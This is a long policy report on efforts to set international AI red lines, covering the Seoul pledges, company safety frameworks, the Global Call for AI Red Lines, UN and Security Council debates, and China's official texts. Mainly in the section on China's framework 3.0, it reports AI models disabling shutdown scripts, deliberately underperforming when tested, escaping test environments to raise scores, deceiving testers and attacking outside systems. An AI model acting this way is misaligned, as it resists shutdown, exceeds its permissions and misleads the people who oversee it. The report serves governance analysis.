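China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, although a Chinese company signed the corporate pledge. China's government does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024) reported that, according to the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, China had not shunned the summit and would be represented on the second day. Siddiqui and colleagues infer that the consensus at Bletchley had limits but that Chinese companies remained willing to engage, and any more specific explanation is also inference.

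The group of countries behind the statement may have been one reason. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union had adopted their own declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Most of the ten were American allies. The same group agreed to connect its publicly funded AI safety institutes, and the ministers then said such institutes had a "unique role" in international cooperation. China had no national AI safety institute at the time. The Chinese organisations that Tse listed as testing AI were a think tank, state-backed laboratories and academic groups. The ministers allowed for "other relevant institutions", so China could have taken part, but it would have joined a system that the United States and its partners had designed.

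China may also have found the content less acceptable than that of the Bletchley Declaration, in which it had agreed to study risks. In Seoul, it would have agreed to promote credible external evaluations of its own frontier models and to help identify thresholds with countries including the United States. Beijing might reasonably have worried about giving a rival a say in deciding when a Chinese model was too dangerous.

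The reference to international human rights law is a less convincing explanation. The ministers mentioned it alongside the weapons conventions, and only "in accordance with each state's obligations". China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also called for protecting human rights.

A preference for the United Nations would fit China's other behaviour in 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly that year, so it was willing to support a US-drafted text. But the resolution was about safe AI for sustainable development and did not require anyone to set risk thresholds. China's support for it therefore does not show whether the venue or the content kept China from signing in Seoul.

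### No shared thresholds in Paris or New Delhi

The ministers' plan had produced little by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) found no common definition or scale for intolerable risks. They recommended ways to set thresholds and cited a January consultation in which The Future Society, a nonprofit, and its partners had urged the summit to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary pledges.

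Governments did not agree on any shared thresholds at the Paris summit. The United States and Britain, which had both signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, refused to sign the summit's joint declaration. The American vice president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The plan for shared thresholds had lost two of its most important supporters, including Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

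The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 does not appear to contain a shared threshold. When the IDAIS scientists met in London two months later, they were still calling for a legal compact to set thresholds for cyberattack.

How the summits are run may be part of the problem. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the series still relied on informal arrangements, an improvised secretariat and agendas chosen by each host. A new host with different priorities could easily drop a plan made in Seoul. The paper recommended a more durable secretariat and separate technical meetings, partly so that growing public participation would not displace work on frontier AI.

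### Which companies published frameworks

The companies had a clearer task than the ministers. They had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the British government added four signatories: the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, and the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to 20, three of them Chinese. The table shows what the companies had published by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

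| Published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

France's Mistral and the American company Inflection had not published a framework either, so the gap is not only Chinese. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Z.ai and Mistral still had not published one, based on evidence up to June 2026. But Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so it may have one that isn't public.

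The thresholds in the published frameworks were often unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. This falls short of the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

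The low scores partly reflect the demanding standard, because the companies had never promised to manage risk as a nuclear plant does. Stelling and colleagues also assessed what companies had written, and the companies' practices may be better or worse. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision. This wording is weaker than the Seoul commitment on when companies would not develop or deploy a model.

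The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approached their red lines. In some cases, it found, they had made a pause depend on what competitors did, although the Seoul pledge contains no exception for competition. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it did not promise to follow alone.

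By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the institute, each made this conditional on several leading companies stopping at once, in countries including the United States and China, under terms that others could verify. Company pledges alone can't create those conditions. Creating them would almost certainly require an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, which the ministers in Seoul had left for later.

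### What Chinese companies promised at home

In December 2024, Chinese companies made separate safety commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found their language similar to that of the Seoul pledge. In both, companies promised to have testers look for severe threats, be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures responsible for security.

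The similarities that the Carnegie Endowment describes between the Chinese commitments and the Seoul pledge do not include thresholds or a promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous. Those were the parts of the Seoul pledge closest to a red line, and Carnegie would likely have mentioned them, so the Chinese commitments probably contain neither. The commitments show that Chinese and Western companies had similar ideas about good safety practice, which is weaker evidence of agreement on red lines than a shared view of what nobody should build. The most explicit Chinese thresholds have come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which did not sign the Seoul pledge.

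Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing and later a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the *AI Safety Index* signed that call. But Zhipu has not published the framework it promised. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it preferred not to release its plans for controlling artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) because its models had not reached that level. Under the Seoul pledge, however, a company is supposed to set its thresholds before a model reaches them.

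Zhipu has nevertheless delayed a release for safety reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in August 2026, the company held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model's hacking skills. Zhipu then let anyone download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills. Zhipu's delay resembles the procedure in the Seoul pledge, but the company hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have led it to withhold the model permanently.

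Most Chinese developers have disclosed even less. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those models had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Of the nine companies, only Z.ai and MiniMax had signed the Seoul pledge. The figure overstates any failure to keep the pledge, because some of the models predate Seoul and many were probably not frontier models. The companies may also have tested models privately and shared the results with Chinese regulators, but foreign governments could not tell which dangers those tests had covered.

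## What does the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask of the UN, and how has the UN responded?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on international AI red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. By early December 2026 they had not agreed on any, and no country appears to have proposed a resolution on red lines in the UN General Assembly. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a forum for dialogue, and the Security Council has held a meeting at which China backed a UN framework for AI and the United States rejected one. Of the subjects on the campaign's list, governments at the UN have agreed to draft new rules only on autonomous weapons, which they had already discussed for 13 years.

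### The launch and the signatories

Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. Three groups organised it: the French Center for AI Safety in Paris, The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the call's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

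By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Many of the best-known signatories are scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and the chemist Jennifer Doudna. The organisers also recruited economists, including Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and 11 former heads of state and ministers, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy. Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international chemical weapons inspectorate, signed as well.

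The most prominent Chinese signatories are Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). All four had already signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The campaign drew Western support from well beyond the scientists who had been meeting since 2023, but its leading Chinese signatories all came from that small group.

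Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed the call as organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, although senior employees of all three signed as individuals, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A company's signature should count for more than an employee's, but Z.ai's is hard to weigh because the company has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

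No government signed the call, but several serving politicians signed in their own names, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, and the Californian state senator Scott Wiener. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Beijing institutes are both on the list, which would be difficult to arrange in a text between governments.

### What the signatories ask for

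The Global Call for AI Red Lines mainly asks governments to reach an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026, make the lines "operational", and back them with robust enforcement. The signatories also want to hold every provider of advanced AI to shared thresholds that build on existing rules and the companies' voluntary commitments.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves the definitions of the red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats, and does not ask for any particular one. This made it easier to sign, because it could attract both people who worry mainly about chatbots and children and people who worry mainly about AI systems that copy themselves. But it also means that the 300 signatures are not evidence of agreement on any one limit, whereas the 24 people who signed the scientists' list in Beijing all accepted the same five red lines.

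The organisers do give examples of red lines that they think could win broad support. Their examples of use red lines would prohibit:

- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches or other critical command-and-control decisions
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deploying AI systems that let users believe they are talking to a human
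- using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to manipulate children covertly
- manipulating large populations with AI systems that are more persuasive than human experts.

Their examples of behaviour red lines would prohibit:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
- deploying AI systems that help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction or that breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
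- developing or deploying AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- developing AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them.

The campaign's first three behaviour examples cover dangers from the Beijing list, but two are weaker than the Beijing versions. The Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack by itself, but the campaign's example would let a developer build such a system and supply it to vetted customers. The scientists also required human "approval and assistance" for self-improvement, while the campaign requires only authorisation. The weapons example is stricter than the Beijing version because it omits the word "substantially". Read literally, it would forbid deploying a model that gave a weapons designer any help.

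The shutdown example could be a problem for open models, because a developer cannot shut down the copies that other people run. Whether an open model breaches it depends on whether the developer must be able to shut down every copy, or whether it is enough that each user can shut down their own. Chinese companies, including Z.ai, publish the weights of some of their best models, so Beijing would have reason to care which interpretation is adopted.

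The organisers also overstate how much governments have already accepted. They describe the nuclear example as a principle on which China and the United States agree, but the 2024 agreement between the two presidents covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the example also includes other command decisions. For the ban on mass surveillance, they cite a 2021 UNESCO recommendation that all 193 member states adopted. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. China was a member, and it still operates one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems.

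### The treaty they have in mind

The organisers think any future treaty should rest on three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that auditors can check, and an independent body, established by the parties, to oversee it. National governments would do most of the enforcement by licensing advanced AI systems, requiring safety audits and punishing violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check systems from any company or country.

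The organisers think the international network of AI safety institutes is well placed to help with that checking. The United States was a founding member of the network but China was not, so Beijing would probably want a different inspector, or a seat in the network before accepting it as the inspector.

The organisers cite the conventions on landmines and on nuclear weapons as evidence that such a treaty is possible, since coalitions of smaller states concluded both without the largest military powers. That precedent suits some AI red lines better than others. A country that gives up landmines has fewer of them whatever its neighbours do, but a ban on self-replicating AI systems without the countries that build frontier AI would mostly bind countries that were not about to build one.

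The campaign also cites the UN's non-binding 2005 declaration on human cloning as a precedent. This is an odd choice for a campaign that relies on common ground, because the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with many abstentions. The United States voted for it, and China and Britain voted against it.

The deadline is also looser than the headline demand suggests. Under the organisers' plan, the last step of 2026 would be either a General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers launching negotiations for a binding treaty. Either way, governments would only be starting to negotiate by the end of the year, and an "international agreement" with "robust enforcement" would take longer.

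### What the workshops agreed on

In the six months after the launch, the organisers held two workshops in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and New Delhi. They report that representatives came from Britain, the European Union, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, along with researchers from AI companies in the United States and "the East". Their list does not include the American or Chinese government.

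According to the campaign, the same six domains of risk surfaced independently at every workshop:

- uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* gives a more detailed account of the London workshop on 4 December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries spoke anonymously. They discussed all six domains, as well as AI control of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, and a broad category of human rights and justice. The paper counts seven domains rather than eight because it combines manipulation and children's safety.

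The campaign's claim is therefore correct for London but leaves out two other subjects on which participants discussed red lines. One was human rights, where they considered a ban on using AI to monitor or target people for their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept such a ban. Leaving out human rights omits one of the clearest disagreements between China and the West, which makes the remaining list look more like something they could share.

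The word "independently" also needs caution, because The Future Society co-organised the campaign, ran the London session as a follow-up to it and selected the participants. One would expect some overlap with the campaign's own examples.

Participants agreed less on specific red lines than on the domains. The Future Society notes that the lines "do not represent full consensus", only ideas that gathered notable support. One proposal on loss of control would ban AI systems that update their own weights in real time. Another would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial services. Participants objected that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any threshold for self-improvement would look arbitrary, and that a capable model without access to money or hardware might persuade a person to obtain them for it.

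Participants also described coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control or rapid growth in capabilities, though not for red lines in every domain. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, several preferred to build on existing treaties, for example by asking international courts to rule that the treaties' prohibitions already cover AI. This would avoid negotiating a new treaty that might be weaker than the existing ones. However, they thought rivalry between the two countries would hinder this approach too, partly because offensive capabilities have strategic value.

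Ten weeks after the launch, one of the campaign's organisers brought together a group in London that doubted a treaty, the campaign's main demand, was the right place to start. Participants broadly agreed that gradual steps would be more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They favoured steps such as adding red lines to government purchasing rules, financing conditions and regulations for particular industries, and writing model laws that countries could adapt. They expected governments to avoid binding international constraints for the time being.

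### Li Qiang, J.D. Vance and Pope Francis

The campaign's website also lists Chinese premier Li Qiang, American vice president J.D. Vance and Pope Francis as supporters of binding international guardrails on AI. It doesn't quote them, and the claim is accurate for only one of them.

In a message for the World Day of Peace, published in December 2023, Pope Francis urged countries to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. The website mentions his support for binding rules in its answer about what has happened since the launch, but Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch.

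Li Qiang's support was less specific. At Davos in January 2024, Li said AI development should have a red line that nobody may cross, but did not say where it should be. In Shanghai in July 2025, he called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus and proposed a new organisation for AI cooperation. A Chinese premier's public use of the phrase "red line" helps the campaign, but it is not an offer to be bound by one.

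Vice President Vance is the least convincing example. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said that international rules should foster the technology rather than strangle it. That position allows some international rules, but not obviously prohibitions. If he has endorsed binding guardrails since, the White House did not follow. At the UN in September 2026, President Trump and his science adviser both rejected global control of AI.

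### The plan for 2026 and what happened

The organisers outlined steps towards a decision by the end of 2026. First, states could endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February by turning the Seoul pledge into shared thresholds. The summit's declaration does not appear to contain any such thresholds.

The second step depended on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and other participants. Within days of the campaign's launch, China's deputy foreign minister called the decision to create them "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

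The resolution that created the two bodies left them poorly suited to setting red lines. Under its terms, the panel's reports should be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the scientists can describe a danger but are not supposed to tell governments what to forbid. The resolution also restricts both bodies to non-military matters, which excludes two of the campaign's examples, nuclear command and autonomous weapons, and would exclude any AI system that an army built for itself.

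The campaign had hoped the panel would publish a thematic brief identifying which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026 and a thematic brief on 21 September, but the brief is about AI agents and the risk of losing human control. It draws on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, summarises the brief's warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Campaigners can use the brief as evidence that a loss-of-control red line is needed, but it does not specify what that line should be.

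The third step was the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. The organisers wanted it to consult scientists, companies and civil society and to record clear and verifiable red lines in an outcome document. No such list appears to have come out of it. One possible reason is that governments put capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computing power to use AI, ahead of safety. In a consultation on priorities for AI governance, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government with little access to AI may see a ban on the most advanced systems as irrelevant to it, or as a way of keeping it behind.

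At the General Assembly in September, Secretary-General António Guterres came closer to the campaign's position. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he asked the leading AI countries to share information on emerging safety risks and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. He also wanted countries to create the conditions for "the responsible pacing of AI". President Trump, who spoke less than an hour later, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He said the United States would monitor AI through its own Department of Justice.

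That left the final step, a resolution or ministerial statement by the end of 2026, but by early December there was no sign of either. The last major meeting on the London participants' list was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States was hosting it, which made an endorsement of red lines there very unlikely.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

In September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a high-level meeting on AI and international security. The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and from the heads of three American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

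Bengio told the Council that AI agents from leading companies had already acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted countries to cooperate on the threats of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He proposed a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI. Licensing would have the same effect as a red line within a jurisdiction if the authority there refused a licence to every system with a given ability.

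OpenAI chief Altman said that before companies build an AI system, they should have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This resembles the duty that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Beijing and Venice. In the press accounts, Altman did not say who would judge the evidence. He also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share information about vulnerabilities. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

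Amodei made the proposal closest to an international red line. Xinhua reported that he wanted countries to start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems, so that each state could assess what frontier models can do and check whether others were keeping their commitments. Finally, he asked for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

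The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids members from developing biological weapons by any means, so for governments the ban would mostly restate an existing duty. That is probably why Amodei expected everyone to support it. The ban would add more if it also required governments to stop companies from releasing models that help terrorists, and if other countries could verify that they had done so. The convention has no inspectors, so verification would be new and the hardest part to negotiate.

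Delangue disagreed with part of this approach. An attack on Hugging Face in July had involved an autonomous AI agent, and Delangue wanted rules requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. But Delangue thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. If so, the remedy is wider access, including through open-source AI. A red line on capabilities could limit that access, since the easiest way to keep a dangerous ability from spreading is to leave it with a few supervised companies.

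#### What the governments answered

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, gave the most favourable reply. Barrot said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and to establish a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company chiefs that governments could not leave the problem to companies. Miliband promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

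Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States. He said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. According to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he also warned against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance and said that countries should develop their own ability to understand and use AI.

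In the speech, Kratsios objected to pauses and to new global institutions. A narrow ban that each country enforced for itself would involve neither, so he did not strictly rule out Amodei's first proposal. In September 2025, Trump had even told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. But Kratsios did reject the kind of independent oversight body that the Global Call asks for.

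China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a global framework for AI set up soon, with the UN as the main channel. Fu asked countries to improve their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to stop terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs from misusing AI. On military AI, Fu called for caution to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and said that humans must always make the final decision. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) covers these points in some detail but does not report Fu naming any capability that AI systems should never have.

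Much of Fu's speech was about access. Fu objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and to forcing countries to choose sides, plainly a criticism of Washington. Fu also encouraged open-source AI, said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. An agreement on these terms would have to give developing countries more technology and more say. Western campaigners tend to treat red lines as a minimum that can be settled before questions of access, but Fu gave no hint that Beijing would separate the two.

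Russia agreed that human control of AI was the first condition for reducing its risks. However, its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia was therefore closer to the US on who should make the rules, though it used the language of human control that China prefers.

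Reuters described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. That fairly summarizes the two speeches, but China supported a UN process and left open what the guardrails would contain. Amodei had proposed a specific prohibition to the Council, and none of the government replies in the press accounts addressed it directly, though Fu's remark about terrorists and criminals came closest. The meeting does not appear to have produced a resolution, and the United States, Russia or China could have vetoed any binding one.

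Fu used slightly firmer language at another Council debate on 24 November, saying that states should treat safety and controllability as a "bottom-line requirement" (底线要求) and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026) includes both statements. The agency's English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), keeps Fu's criticism of technological barriers but omits these two statements, the part of his position most relevant to red lines.

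### Autonomous weapons

Governments have gone further on autonomous weapons than on any other new prohibition on the campaign's list. Guterres had long called for a legally binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes a debate two days after the Global Call's launch, where he repeated the request. In a farewell speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, he said that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

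There will be no treaty by that deadline. On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process ending in a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

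The decision had little to do with the Global Call, which came more than a decade after the talks began, but it may still help in judging the campaign's chances. A ban on weapons that choose and kill human targets by themselves is a use red line that almost anyone can understand, and a secretary-general and many smaller states have supported it, yet it took 13 years to reach the drafting stage. Proposals to forbid AI systems from having certain abilities are harder to define and have not been through a comparable negotiation.

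The drafters will also have to define human control. The London participants pointed out that it is difficult to tell from outside whether a soldier has considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it. Participants also disagreed about the venue, according to The Future Society. Several saw the existing UN talks as the main place to settle the issue, while others feared that the many non-democratic states involved would block or weaken the rules. In November, though, it was the United States that proposed a slow, nonbinding process.

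## Which red lines has China's government accepted?

Chinese official texts warn about every danger on the scientists' 2024 Beijing list, but China appears to have no law against any of the AI capabilities the list would forbid. The most detailed of these texts, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026, is guidance for companies. China's binding AI rules deal mainly with what AI services show the public. The clearest red line Beijing has accepted is on how AI is used. In 2024, it agreed with Washington that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

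### "Always under human control"

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a short list of principles for all countries. One is that organisations developing AI should ensure that it always remains under human control. Others are that governments should stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from misusing AI, and that countries, especially major powers, should be prudent about military AI. The Initiative does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or self-replication. It is a diplomatic proposal, so it does not legally bind anyone, including Chinese companies.

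Xi repeated the formula in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A month later Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry, quoted him in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026) as saying that countries should take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and always keep AI under human control. Chinese regulators give both kinds of risk fairly specific meanings. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computing hardware. Secondary risks are AI's effects on society, ethics and the environment, and they include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

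Xi's formula leaves open who must have control, how much of it they need, and how anyone would check. A company whose engineers could switch off an AI system might claim to meet the standard even if the system could copy itself, which the scientists' red line would not allow.

Chinese diplomats also apply the formula to weapons. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that "all relevant weapon systems" should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This is close to a red line on use, but its scope depends on which systems Beijing considers relevant.

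### Three versions of the safety framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It wrote the framework to implement Xi's Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards office in China.

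Version 1.0 was much more specific than the Initiative. It warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that attackers could use it to automate cyberattacks. It also described a future in which AI systems acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and try to take control from humans. Chinese officials had put self-replication and power-seeking into a public document within six months of the scientists' meeting in Beijing. But they presented both as future possibilities, and AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* notes that the document applies mainly to the private sector rather than the government.

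SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the committee kept the same structure for version 2.0 but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them. The new version again covered weapons, this time as a loss of control over dangerous knowledge. Li Qiang's glossary entry at Tsinghua treats the subject the same way. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing focus on information content. They read the framework as a statement of what technical experts and policy advisers in China think, and advisers can worry about a danger that the leadership has not decided to act on. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reported that leading companies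 had helped to draft the framework.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, no longer treats loss of control as mainly a problem for the future. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, with models improving themselves recursively, and that people should be alert to whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. It also warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around its safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities, or refuse instructions.

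The drafters illustrate this with three examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In the third example, models broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which is very similar to what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

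The framework covers cyberattacks separately and distinguishes between people who use AI to attack and AI agents that start attacking on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. According to the framework, such agents could, in serious cases, cause large-scale incidents without warning.

The table compares these texts with the scientists' list.

| Beijing red line (2024) | What Chinese official texts warn about | Main difference from the scientists' line |
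|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Self-replication (version 1.0), recursive self-improvement (3.0) | Officials treat it as a trend to watch. The scientists would forbid the ability unless humans approve and assist. |
| Power seeking | AI seeking power (1.0), models taking permissions and resources without authorisation (3.0) | Version 3.0 asks whether the model had authorisation, which is easier to judge than "unduly". |
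| Assisting weapon development | Non-experts and extremists gaining help with nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (1.0, 2.0) | The concern is outsiders. The scientists' wording could also cover governments' own laboratories. |
| Cyberattacks | Automated attacks (1.0), attacks that AI agents start by themselves (3.0) | Officials also include attacks that people direct. |
| Deception | Models misleading testers and hiding abilities (3.0) | Officials include deception on any subject, where the scientists covered only deception about the other red lines. |

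TC260 and the scientists are concerned about much the same risks, especially deception, which TC260 describes more concretely. But the scientists wanted no system with these abilities ever to exist, while TC260 wants companies to identify the risk, grade its severity and choose matching safeguards. That approach is closer to the intolerable-risk thresholds of the Seoul pledge than to a prohibition.

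Version 3.0 of the framework leaves room for further commitments. Its general principles include a proposal to "actively study" consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). This commits China only to studying the question, but it does mean that an official body has put catastrophic risk on the agenda for international agreement. The same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

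### Whom the rules bind

The framework is not law. The presenter of *News 1+1*, a programme on Chinese state television, described version 3.0 as guidance and asked how companies could be made to follow it. According to a transcript of the interview, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law answered that regulators can judge a company against it when they supervise the company. Chinese companies depend on their regulators' goodwill, so the guidance probably has more influence than a voluntary code would in the United States. But a foreign government couldn't point to a rule that a Chinese developer had broken.

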